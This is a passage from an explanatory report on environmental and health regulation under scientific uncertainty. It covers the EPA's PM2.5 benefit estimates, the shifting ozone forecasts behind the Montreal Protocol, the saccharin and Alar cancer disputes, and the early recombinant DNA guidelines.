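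The court later let the rule stand while EPA wrote a replacement, which set a limit for each state and allowed little trading between states. Allowances sold for 56 cents each at EPA's 2012 auction. The market collapsed because of a dispute over what the statute permitted, without anyone refuting the science of acid rain or PM2.5. Emissions did not rebound, because other rules by then required plants to cut more than the 1990 law did.

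### The dispute over PM2.5 benefits

EPA came to rely on the benefits of reducing PM2.5 well beyond acid rain. The agency has said that lower PM2.5 and ozone supplied most or all of the benefits it could value in dollars for many air rules, including rules aimed at other pollutants. Anyone who wanted to weaken those rules therefore had a reason to attack the PM2.5 estimates. Joe Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, told Bloomberg Law that the fossil fuel industry and the first Trump administration had tried for years to exclude those estimates (*Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation*, 2026).

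In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing PM2.5 and ozone. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the change to 12 January, when EPA released its analysis of a rule on new gas turbines.

In that analysis, EPA (2026) argues that its earlier estimates gave the public a "false sense of precision". It had often published a single figure when it should have given a range. It had also used a shortcut that assigned every ton of pollution the same average harm, although a ton released upwind of a city does more damage than one released in a desert. As the air gets cleaner, estimates depend more on the effects of pollution at low concentrations, which EPA considers more uncertain. The agency says it will keep counting tons of emissions and return to dollar values once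 it is confident in its models.

Some of this criticism is fair. Fan and Wang (2020) wrote in *The impact of PM2.5 on mortality in older adults* that the evidence that low concentrations cause deaths among older people was still limited. But doubts about the harm from low concentrations matter less for the acid rain programme, which began when the air was dirtier. Even if its health benefits were only a tenth of Schmalensee and Stavins's lowest estimate, the programme would still have returned almost $5 for every dollar spent.

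The critics object mainly to the remedy. In *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, Robinson points out that a wide range is more useful than no number, and that leaving a benefit out encourages people to treat it as zero. EPA had expected its 2024 standard for PM2.5 to cost about $590 million in 2032 and bring more than $22 billion in benefits. The benefit estimate would have to be almost 40 times too high before the costs outweighed the benefits.

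EPA relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit for one type of efficient turbine and valued the savings to operators at $53–106 million, using a 3% discount rate. It put no dollar value on the extra nitrogen oxides from those turbines, which it expected to reach 282–563 tons a year by 2032. However, it expected the rule as a whole to reduce emissions slightly by then.

An EPA spokesperson told ABC News that "not monetizing" health effects did not mean ignoring them (Jacobo, 2026, *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution*). But counting emissions does not show how many people will fall ill, and *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* (Samantaroy, 2026) found no analysis of health benefits in the turbine rule.

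The effect of the change is uncertain. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to consider health when setting national air quality standards and forbids it to consider costs, so those standards do not rest on a dollar estimate. For other rules, Jeff Holmstead, a former head of EPA's air office, told NPR that courts have not specified how the agency must weigh costs against benefits, according to his law firm, Bracewell (2026). The legal scholar Dan Farber thinks it is arbitrary to drop the benefits because they are uncertain, and the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of the airbag rule for being arbitrary. The health researcher Michael Brauer expects more lawsuits and thinks the missing figures may even make it harder for EPA to justify weaker rules.

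EPA has already lost one attempt to remove a PM2.5 rule quickly. In 2024 it lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air, and industry groups and Republican attorneys general from 24 states sued. In November 2025 the agency asked the court to cancel its own rule, partly on the ground that it should have considered costs. On 26 June 2026 the D.C. Circuit unanimously refused. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, sees the request as an attempt to avoid the ordinary procedure for repealing a rule. The new limit may not last, because the same ruling allows EPA to reopen a standard early without the thorough review that usually precedes a change, as a lawyer at Bracewell (2026) noted.

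The dispute does not threaten the 1990 cap on sulphur dioxide, because the cap is in a statute and Congress does not have to defend its laws with benefit estimates. Newer rules are more vulnerable to it. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing federal standards for cars and power plants would eliminate about $780 billion in benefits from cleaner air, on top of the climate benefits.

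## The ozone layer: a treaty signed while the forecasts kept changing

Ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly ten miles up, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. From about 1970, scientists warned that people might be thinning the ozone in several ways, and they kept revising their estimates of the damage. By the time governments agreed in 1987 on a treaty to protect the ozone layer, the official American forecast of the damage had doubled and then fallen by more than three-quarters.

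### The fight over supersonic airliners

The first public dispute about ozone concerned aircraft. In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to developing a supersonic transport (SST), a faster-than-sound airliner that would compete with the Anglo-French Concorde. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history of the project, cost and noise were problems from the start. The research institute that supplied Kennedy's market estimates had found "no economic justification" for the plane. Its design weight then grew from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, which made the sonic boom louder. When the government tested eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for five months in 1964, more than 15,000 people complained, and only 73% of those polled thought they could learn to live with the noise. The final design would have produced stronger booms than those in the test.

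The first suspected threat to the ozone layer was water vapour from supersonic transport aircraft (SSTs). Chemists in the late 1960s thought traces of water caused most of the natural destruction of ozone, and they expected a fleet of SSTs to add about 10% to the water in the stratosphere. A review panel warned President Nixon in 1969 that water in the exhaust might seriously affect the upper atmosphere. The US Department of Transportation told critics that officials had been asking about water vapour for five or six years.

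In 1970 and 1971 the chemists Paul Crutzen and Harold Johnston showed that nitrogen oxides destroy much more natural ozone than water does. Jet engines produce nitrogen oxides too, and by the estimates of the time a fleet of supersonic transports (SSTs) would have doubled the amount in the stratosphere. Critics of the SST therefore had a new reason to oppose it.

On 24 March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring $134 million for two prototypes, according to LCV's *1971 Scorecard Vote* (1971), an environmental group's record of senators' votes. The House changed its mind in May, but the Senate did not, and the project ended.

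Ozone was probably a minor reason for the defeat of the supersonic transport (SST). The historian David Suisman argues in *The Great Boomdoggle* that sonic booms were the key to the opposition's victory, while *The Supersonic Transport* credits a popular belief that taxpayers were paying for an unprofitable nuisance. According to Time's *Pre-Mortem on the SST* (1974), environmentalists did raise nitrogen oxides during the 1971 debate, but Johnston's paper came out only in August, after the March vote. Three senators switching sides would have reversed that vote, so fear for the ozone layer may have tipped it, though the case against the plane was strong without ozone.

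In 1974, a model that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the Department of Transportation supported the fears about nitrogen oxides. A few years later, new measurements of reaction rates led modellers to predict that SSTs would slightly increase total ozone, but by the early 1980s they were predicting a loss again. Nitrogen oxides destroy ozone high in the stratosphere but help to form it lower down, so small corrections to the chemistry could change which effect was larger. The question was still open enough for Johnston (1992) to revisit, in *Stratospheric Aircraft*, how a commercially viable fleet would affect ozone.

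### How CFCs destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. They were popular because they don't burn, poison people or react with much else. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland pointed out that this stability was a problem. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the air and nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere over many years. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom, which attacks ozone in two steps:

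Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction turns an ozone molecule into ordinary oxygen. The second uses up a free oxygen atom that could have formed new ozone, and it releases the chlorine atom to start again. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explained in 1982 that a substance present at parts per billion can control ozone, which is present at about 10 parts per million, if each atom goes through such a cycle 10,000 times.

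The chlorine can react with methane to form hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone. Hydroxyl (OH) can then react with the hydrogen chloride and release the chlorine. The size of the ozone loss therefore depends on how much of the chlorine is inactive at any time, and chemists in 1974 understood that fraction much less well than the two-step cycle.

Rowland and Molina predicted that ozone would decline by 7 to 13% over a century, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992). A federal task force advised in 1975 that the government would probably have to restrict CFCs unless new evidence removed the concern. In 1978 the United States banned them as propellants in most spray cans. Manufacturers could switch to other gases or pumps at little cost, so the ban was easy to defend even though the size of the danger was uncertain. The ban did not cover refrigerators and air conditioners,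 where CFCs were harder to replace.

### Four forecasts in eight years

The Academies published four estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it went on releasing CFCs.

| Year of report | Eventual ozone loss | What had changed in the chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | Models now included chlorine nitrate, which locks up chlorine |
| 1979 | 16.5% | A new measurement implied more OH, which frees chlorine |
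| 1982 | 5–9% | Further measurements implied less OH |
| 1984 | 2–4% | Chemists corrected more reaction rates |

Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported that half of the 16.5% ozone loss was expected within 30 years. He also reported that, according to a British government study, such estimates were of doubtful significance because scientists understood so little about ozone depletion.

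OH had such a large effect because it freed chlorine from hydrogen chloride and also converted nitrogen oxides into nitric acid. This left less nitric oxide to remove the chlorine monoxide (ClO) that takes part in the ozone-destroying cycle. The National Academies showed in 1982 that, as a result, ClO rises with the square of OH. A model with 40% too much OH would have almost twice as much ClO as it should (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). Two scientists had noticed in 1978 that the models would match measurements of the stratosphere better if they contained less OH.

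Other gases also complicated the forecasts. Carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the destruction of ozone, and methane converts chlorine into a form that does not destroy ozone. Reason notes that by 1984 the Academies thought total ozone might increase.

By 1986 the models contained at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 more driven by sunlight, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), and chemists had only recently measured most of the rates accurately. Most of the corrections happened to lower the predicted ozone loss. Rowland complained that the CFC industry "jumped all over those low numbers" to justify continued production. The industry had a fair point, since a 2% loss is a much weaker reason to give up a useful chemical than a 16.5% loss. But the corrections concerned how much chlorine was active, and none of them cast doubt on the findings that CFCs release chlorine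 in the stratosphere and that chlorine destroys ozone there.

### The hole that no model predicted

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% in spring. The loss was so large that they had at first suspected their instruments. The latest American forecast was for a worldwide loss of 2 to 4% many decades later.

Modellers had spent more than a dozen years studying threats to ozone such as aircraft, CFCs and fertiliser, as the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) recounted in its 1985 assessment. But they had treated the stratosphere almost entirely as a mixture of gases. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate barely react with each other as gases, so in the models most of the chlorine stayed harmlessly in those two compounds. In the Antarctic winter, strong winds circle the pole and trap air so cold that thin clouds form in the stratosphere.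 The two compounds react quickly on the surfaces of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone within weeks. The particles also retain nitric acid, so few nitrogen oxides are left to turn the chlorine back into harmless compounds.

Adding reactions on particles also improved the forecasts elsewhere, though they still underestimated the loss. The 1991 international assessment compared models with the ozone losses measured over the middle latitudes in the 1980s. Models with only gas reactions predicted far too little loss. In the north, models that also included reactions on particles reproduced most of the summer loss but only about half of the winter loss.

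Scientists did not yet agree that chlorine was causing the Antarctic ozone hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They knew that the hole was real and had found unusually high levels of active chlorine inside it. But some researchers thought that a change in winds was bringing in air with little ozone, and others blamed nitrogen oxides that high solar activity had produced. Research aircraft were still flying into the hole from southern Chile during the week of the signing. The research team announced strong evidence that chlorine was the cause on 30 September, two weeks after the signing.

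The ozone hole no doubt alarmed the public and the diplomats, but the formal case for the treaty was the forecast of gradual worldwide ozone loss. That forecast was contested and turned out to underestimate the loss.

### Why the industry changed sides

CFC producers had argued since 1974 that regulation was premature, but in September 1986 their main American lobby accepted international limits on the growth of CFC production. In early March 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, still refused to stop making CFCs. On 24 March it promised to stop, nine days after a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere as well.

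Both the evidence and the companies' interests contributed to the change. American producers had already lost the spray-can market and feared that Congress would restrict them further while their European rivals carried on. A treaty would bind everyone and create demand for substitutes that cost more than CFCs. By 1989, according to NOAA's assessment that year, fifteen producers were sponsoring a study of whether those substitutes were safe for the environment. Companies that had invested in substitutes did not want cheap CFCs to return, so their interest in the treaty outlasted its early years.

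### A treaty built for revision

The Protocol that 24 countries signed in 1987 required them to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Even with those cuts, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising. The treaty succeeded because governments strengthened it repeatedly, and its text made this unusually easy.

Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years. Governments can then use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. They normally decide by consensus, with a two-thirds vote as a last resort, and the new limit binds every member about six months later without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

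Countries had a reason to join because members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a Multilateral Fund, which WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes as helping them meet their obligations. Every country has now ratified the Protocol.

In 1990 governments replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Almost all the adjustments made the rules stricter, whereas the rules for gene splicing were relaxed as the feared hazard did not appear.

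The treaty's members later used it to address climate change. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed in the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. CFCs also warm the climate, so the original treaty had already limited warming, a benefit few people had sought from it. IISD (2025), a sustainable development institute, cites an estimate that the treaty's measures will prevent up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

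The revision procedure has been slower to close one gap, the treaty's exemption for CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, or raw materials for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace this exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the feedstock escapes. The actual share is higher, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these leaks, along with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade. In November 2025, governments postponed a decision on feedstocks, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). A year later they agreed on $695 million for the fund, including $360 million in new money, but the Ozone Secretariat says they could not agree on how to strengthen the treaty's institutions.

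### Recovery, and the repeal movement that faded

The treaty's members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole appeared. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) cites the 2022 scientific assessment's projection that, under current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

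The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because unusually strong winds around the pole kept a larger area cold. NOAA (2026) reports an estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels, and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

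The changing forecasts gave opponents an argument. Reason's 1992 article stressed how wildly the predictions had fluctuated, and in 1995 Republican members of Congress introduced bills to repeal or delay the American phase-out. Arizona passed a law declaring it legal to make CFCs in the state. The congressional bills failed, federal law overrode Arizona's, and the opposition faded.

By then the case against the treaty was weak. Forecasts of ozone loss had been both too high and too low, and the worst error was failing to predict the ozone hole, so it was hard to argue that scientists had simply exaggerated. Measurements from inside the hole had confirmed that chlorine destroys ozone. Most CFC users had found substitutes, and businesses that had trouble replacing an ozone-depleting chemical could ask for an exemption instead of attacking the treaty. American strawberry growers, for example,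 kept using methyl bromide, a soil fumigant that depletes ozone, for years after its 2005 phase-out deadline.

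## Saccharin and Alar: cancer warnings and the laws passed against them

Attempts in Congress to undo the phase-out of CFCs failed, but in 1977 Congress blocked a ban on the sweetener saccharin little more than seven months after regulators proposed it. After a 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, about a dozen states made it easier for farmers to sue people who call their food unsafe. Both cancer warnings relied on tumours in laboratory rodents. The saccharin tumours later turned out to have no bearing on people. Campaigners exaggerated the danger of Alar, but nobody disproved that danger.

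### The Delaney clause

In 1958 Congress added the Delaney clause, named after the congressman who introduced it, to the law on food additives. Under the clause, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may not treat an additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. The agency cannot consider the additive's benefits or how small the risk is.

Other regulators had more discretion. In April 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned tris, a flame retardant that caused cancer in rodents, from children's clothing. The commission considered the cost of the ban and the available substitutes, and did not extend the ban to adult clothing.

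The clause had a respectable defence. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that laboratory tests could show that a substance was likely to cause cancer in people, but not how many would get it. Without that number, officials weighing the risk against the benefits would largely be guessing.

### The Canadian rat study

Manufacturers had used saccharin since about 1900. By the early 1970s two long experiments had found bladder tumours in rats that ate large amounts of it, but in 1974 the National Academy of Sciences objected that the cause might be an impurity, ortho-toluenesulfonamide (OTS).

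Canadian government scientists tested saccharin and its impurity OTS separately. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Cancer Testing Technology and Saccharin* (1977), they fed 100 rats ordinary food and another 100 the same food with 5% saccharin, purified of OTS. They then bred the rats and kept the offspring on their parents' diet, so the second generation was exposed from conception. Other rats received OTS.

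| Rats with bladder tumours | No saccharin | 5% saccharin |
|---|---|---|
| Males, first generation | 1 of 36 | 7 of 38 |
| Males, second generation | 0 of 42 | 12 of 45 |
| Females, first generation | 0 of 38 | 0 of 40 |
| Females, second generation | 0 of 47 | 2 of 49 |

OTS did not cause tumours. If saccharin were harmless too, chance would produce a difference as large as the one in the second generation only about 3 times in 1,000. This was also the third two-generation experiment to find that saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats.

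Researchers had a good reason to use such a high dose, though it was easy to mock because a person would have to drink 800 diet sodas a day to match it. A substance that gave cancer to one person in 10,000 would cause 20,000 cases in a country of 200 million, but a test on 100 rats with the same risk would almost certainly find nothing. Researchers therefore raise the dose until an effect would be visible, and assume that smaller doses cause the same cancer less often. The method fails if a huge dose does something to the animal that a small dose would never do to a person.

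Saccharin was among the weakest carcinogens yet identified in rat studies, but millions of people consumed it. Science for the People's *Sack Saccharin*, which defended the Delaney clause, calculated that saccharin would cause 1,200 cancers a year in the United States. Other estimates were as high as several thousand. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that such figures might be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100.

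Studies of people had found no link between saccharin and bladder cancer, but they were too weak to rule one out. For example, a British study of diabetics, who use more saccharin than most people, recorded only four deaths from bladder cancer.

### How Congress blocked the ban

On 9 March 1977 the FDA announced that the law required it to remove saccharin from food. Its formal proposal in April would have let manufacturers keep selling saccharin as a drug if they could prove that it improved health, which nobody had ever tested. Saccharin was the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, because the FDA had banned its rival, cyclamate, in 1969. Diabetics and dieters valued it, and according to Time, manufacturers and consumers flooded Congress with complaints.

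The U.S. *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* became law on 23 November 1977. For 18 months it barred the FDA from restricting saccharin on the basis of existing cancer studies, though the agency could still act on new ones. Products containing saccharin had to carry a label warning that it had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Congress later extended the moratorium several times but left the Delaney clause in place.

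Public anger stopped the ban before the science changed. Congress had also ordered a review of the evidence, and in 1978 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that saccharin was a potential cause of cancer in people, though a weak one. NZPA-Reuter's *Saccharin ‘cancer risk’* reports that the academy worried most about the young, who drank a lot of diet soda. The academy broadly agreed with the FDA about the hazard, but the ban stayed blocked.

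### Why the rats got cancer

Researchers eventually found that the tumours depended on the unusual chemistry of rat urine. *Saccharin and Its Salts* (1999), a review by the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, describes how. At high doses, sodium saccharin causes a solid containing calcium phosphate to form in the urine. The solid injures the bladder lining, the surviving cells multiply to repair the damage, and this growth leads to tumours. The solid forms only in concentrated urine that is not too acidic and contains a lot of calcium phosphate and protein, a combination that only rats appear to have.

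Other sodium salts can have the same effect at high doses, but the acid form of saccharin, which contains no sodium, does not. FDA's scientists had come close to this explanation in 1973. They checked whether the rats with bladder stones were the ones that got cancer, and they fed one group a different sodium salt. Neither test suggested another explanation, so saccharin itself remained the suspected cause.

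The human evidence had also improved. An early Canadian study had found about 1.6 times the usual risk of bladder cancer among men who used artificial sweeteners, though not among women. Larger studies, including one of several thousand Americans, did not confirm it. IARC classed saccharin as "not classifiable", which is weaker than calling it safe. European regulators have since judged the rat tumours irrelevant to people and raised the acceptable daily intake from 3.8 to 9 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (Castle, Andreassen and colleagues, 2024, *Re‐evaluation of saccharin and its sodium, potassium and calcium salts (E 954)*).

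American officials were slow to act on the new evidence. The FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991, but in 1997 a federal advisory panel still recommended keeping saccharin on the government's list of suspected carcinogens, according to the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences' *Panel Recommends that Saccharin Remain on U.S. List of Carcinogens* (1997). The government removed it in May 2000. Kenneth Olden, the institute's director, still defended the original decision as a "prudent, protective step" (News On 6's *Saccharin Dropped From Cancer List*).

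The 1977 act allowed health officials to drop the warning label whenever the science changed, but Congress eventually removed it instead. President Clinton signed the repeal on 21 December 2000, according to Food Engineering's *Congress Clears Saccharin*. EPA stopped classing saccharin as hazardous waste only ten years later, after companies petitioned it (KUNC, *Saccharin Sweet Now Comes Without Hazardous Baggage*, 2010).

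Americans had therefore read a cancer warning for 23 years about a danger that did not exist. The harm is hard to measure, since nobody had shown that saccharin made its users healthier. The rule that led to the mistake is still in force. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of the food dye Red No. 3 under a matching clause for colourings, although it accepted that the dye causes tumours in male rats through a mechanism that does not occur in people.

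### The case against Alar

Alar was the trade name of daminozide, which growers sprayed on apples to control their growth and improve the fruit. It breaks down into UDMH, and the dispute was mostly about whether that chemical causes cancer. The Delaney clause did not cover pesticide residues on fresh produce, so EPA could weigh Alar's risk against its benefits.

In 1985 EPA proposed ending Alar's use on food, but its scientific advisers were unconvinced. According to the Los Angeles Times' *It's About Apples, and Growers' Attempt to Make Them Redder*, the case depended on one 1977 study, and the manufacturer, Uniroyal, complained that the animals had received a single massive dose. The American Council on Science and Health (2009), a group that often sides with industry, points out that a British government panel later criticised the early studies for poor records and a lack of proper control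 animals. In January 1986 EPA let growers keep using Alar while Uniroyal ran better tests.

According to *All About Alar*, an account by the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, Gerber had stopped accepting Alar-treated apples for baby food by 1986, without waiting for a ban, and Mott's did the same for its juice.

In February 1989 NRDC published *Intolerable Risk*, a report on pesticides in children's food. NRDC's publicist had given the story exclusively to the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, which told viewers that Alar could cause cancer in children. Apple sales fell sharply. The Spokesman-Review cites an estimate by university economists that the scare cost Washington State's apple industry $133 million.

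NRDC estimated that Alar would give cancer to 250 of every million children who ate it. EPA's estimate was 45 per million. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, which defends NRDC, attributes the gap partly to method. NRDC used a newer but smaller survey of what people ate, and it criticised EPA for calculating the risk as if everyone were an adult. That criticism was reasonable, because children eat more apples for their weight than adults do.

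Neither figure justified a panic. About one American in five died of cancer, or 200,000 in every million, so even NRDC's estimate would have added little to a child's lifetime risk. But EPA's lower figure, 45 per million, was still a reason to act. Observers told the Los Angeles Times that the agency almost always acted on a lifetime risk above 10 per million. The exaggeration affected people's fear more than EPA's grounds for removing the chemical.

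The case against Alar grew stronger after the broadcast. In May 1989 EPA released early results from a new study in which UDMH caused blood-vessel tumours in mice. The agency also raised its estimate of Alar use to 15% of the apple crop, though it called the risk over the time needed for a ban "not unreasonably high" (Los Angeles Times' *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical*). Within a month Uniroyal announced it would stop selling the chemical in the United States (Newton's encyclopedia entry on Alar). In November EPA agreed to Uniroyal's request to cancel all food uses, and ordered the company to finish three cancer studies of UDMH (EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989)). Nurseries could still use Alar on ornamental plants.

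Critics raised the same objection to the mouse experiments as to the saccharin studies. The American Council on Science and Health notes that in one UDMH study the dose was so toxic that 80% of the male mice died early. That is a good reason to doubt the size of the risk to people, but it does not explain away the tumours in the way that the chemistry of rat urine did for saccharin.

The campaign may have affected when Alar sales ended more than whether they ended. According to the council, EPA had ordered a phase-out a few weeks before the broadcast, to be completed by July 1990. NRDC counters that the agency had proposed bans before and backed down. If EPA would have kept to its timetable, the scare ended sales about a year early.

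### The growers' lawsuit and the food-disparagement laws

The growers did not try to bring Alar back, but in late 1990 twenty of them sued CBS, NRDC and others on behalf of about 4,000 Washington growers. They claimed product disparagement, which resembles libel but concerns goods. By 1992 CBS was the only defendant left.

To win, the growers had to prove that the broadcast was false. A federal court ruled in 1993 that they had not, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in *Auvil v. CBS 60 Minutes* (1995). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. This burden of proof protects people who make contested arguments, because a warning about a chemical is hard to prove false while experts still disagree about it.

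Farm and pesticide lobbyists asked state legislatures for food-disparagement laws, and eleven states had passed them by about 1996. One law defined false information as information "not based on reliable scientific facts or data", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Under that definition, a grower could win by showing that the evidence for a warning was poor, without showing that the food was safe. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill because he feared it would inhibit debate about health.

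Few people have sued under these laws. In the best-known case, Texas cattle ranchers sued Oprah Winfrey over a 1996 television discussion of mad cow disease. The judge threw out the claim under the state's food law, a jury rejected the remaining claims in 1998, and an appeals court upheld the result.

Beef Products Inc. did better when it sued ABC in South Dakota in 2012 over reports about a beef product that critics called "pink slime". Food Safety News' *Alar Case Is Precedent for BPI v. ABC* (2012) expected the company's lawyers to have studied the Alar ruling closely, since they too might have to prove falsity. No court decided that question, because ABC settled during the trial in 2017. Its parent company, Disney, recorded a $177 million charge. Defending a suit can be expensive even for a defendant who wins. The Alar case lasted five years and ran up about $1 million in legal costs.

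### Why the saccharin ban failed and the Alar withdrawal lasted

In 1977 the FDA had better evidence against saccharin than the EPA had against Alar in 1985, yet the saccharin ban failed and Alar disappeared from food. The outcomes depended more on who would miss the product than on the evidence. Millions of people chose saccharin and had no substitute, so they complained to Congress. Alar gave shoppers little noticeable benefit, and most growers already managed without it. Uniroyal had also withdrawn Alar voluntarily, so Alar's supporters had no ban to repeal.

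Saccharin's exoneration therefore came too late to explain what happened to the ban, although it did end the warning label. The exaggeration about Alar hurt the people who made the argument, and later critics of food, more than it hurt the policy.

It is less clear whether the public lost trust in anyone. The complaints to Congress show that people wanted to keep saccharin, but they may still have believed the FDA about other additives. The collapse in apple sales suggests that in 1989 many shoppers found a television programme and a campaign group more convincing than the EPA. The growers' lawsuit and the state laws show how angry farmers were at the campaigners, but farmers had lost money and were hardly typical of the public.

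## Recombinant DNA: strict rules relaxed as the feared hazard failed to appear

The cancer warning on saccharin remained for years after researchers explained the rat tumours. American rules on gene splicing also guarded against a danger that never appeared, but officials corrected them much faster. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American medical research, issued strict rules in 1976 and began to relax them at the end of 1978. By about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to universities and other local institutions.

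### The feared epidemic

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. A researcher cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme, joins it to a fragment from another organism and puts the enlarged loop back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign fragment every time it divides. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, points out that the fragment is usually one gene or less, while the bacterium has thousands of its own.

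In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His laboratory also planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When his student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that the bacteria could escape from the laboratory, settle in people's intestines and spread genes that cause cancer. Berg postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*.

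SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, so there was already some evidence about its effects in people. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that by 1973 several million recipients had shown no sign of extra cancer. But viral genes that multiply inside gut bacteria might behave differently from a virus received once in a vaccine.

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made gene splicing much easier. Scientists began to phone Berg for materials, and he later said some of them planned "some kind of horror experiment" without having thought about the danger (Distillations, *An Absolute Good?*, 2025). In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or a toxin-making ability they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour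 viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The moratorium was voluntary, but scientists universally observed it.

### Asilomar and the 1976 rules

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. Nobody could measure the risks, and the experiments most likely to reveal them were the ones the scientists were thinking of restricting. On the third evening, lawyers warned them that they might be liable for accidents. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants approved it the next day, with only four or five voting against it. James Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter, were among the opponents.

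The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* let most of the work resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. It proposed standards that would be "greater at the beginning" and change as scientists learned more. It called for postponing some experiments, including those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. It also recommended biological containment, which means working with organisms that cannot live outside the laboratory.

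NIH's advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended. The full guidelines, issued in June 1976, banned some experiments and assigned each of the others one of four levels of physical containment.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice, as in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
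| P3 | Air flowing inward throughout the laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, airlocks, and showers on leaving |

Each experiment also needed a level of biological containment. EK1 required K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had used for decades. EK2 strains needed nutrients that are scarce in nature and were sensitive to sunlight and bile. Only one EK2 bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

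The guidelines bound institutions that received NIH money, and other federal agencies adopted them too. Private companies were free to ignore them.

### Testing the threat model

A modified bacterium could start an epidemic only if it escaped, survived in people, made them ill and spread between them. In June 1977 experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could do this. They agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. A bacterium needs many traits working together to colonise the gut and cause an epidemic, and a single fragment of foreign DNA was very unlikely to supply them all.

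The specially weakened strains added less protection than scientists believed at the time. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that they were less crippled than their designers had intended. The case for safety therefore depended mostly on K-12 itself being harmless.

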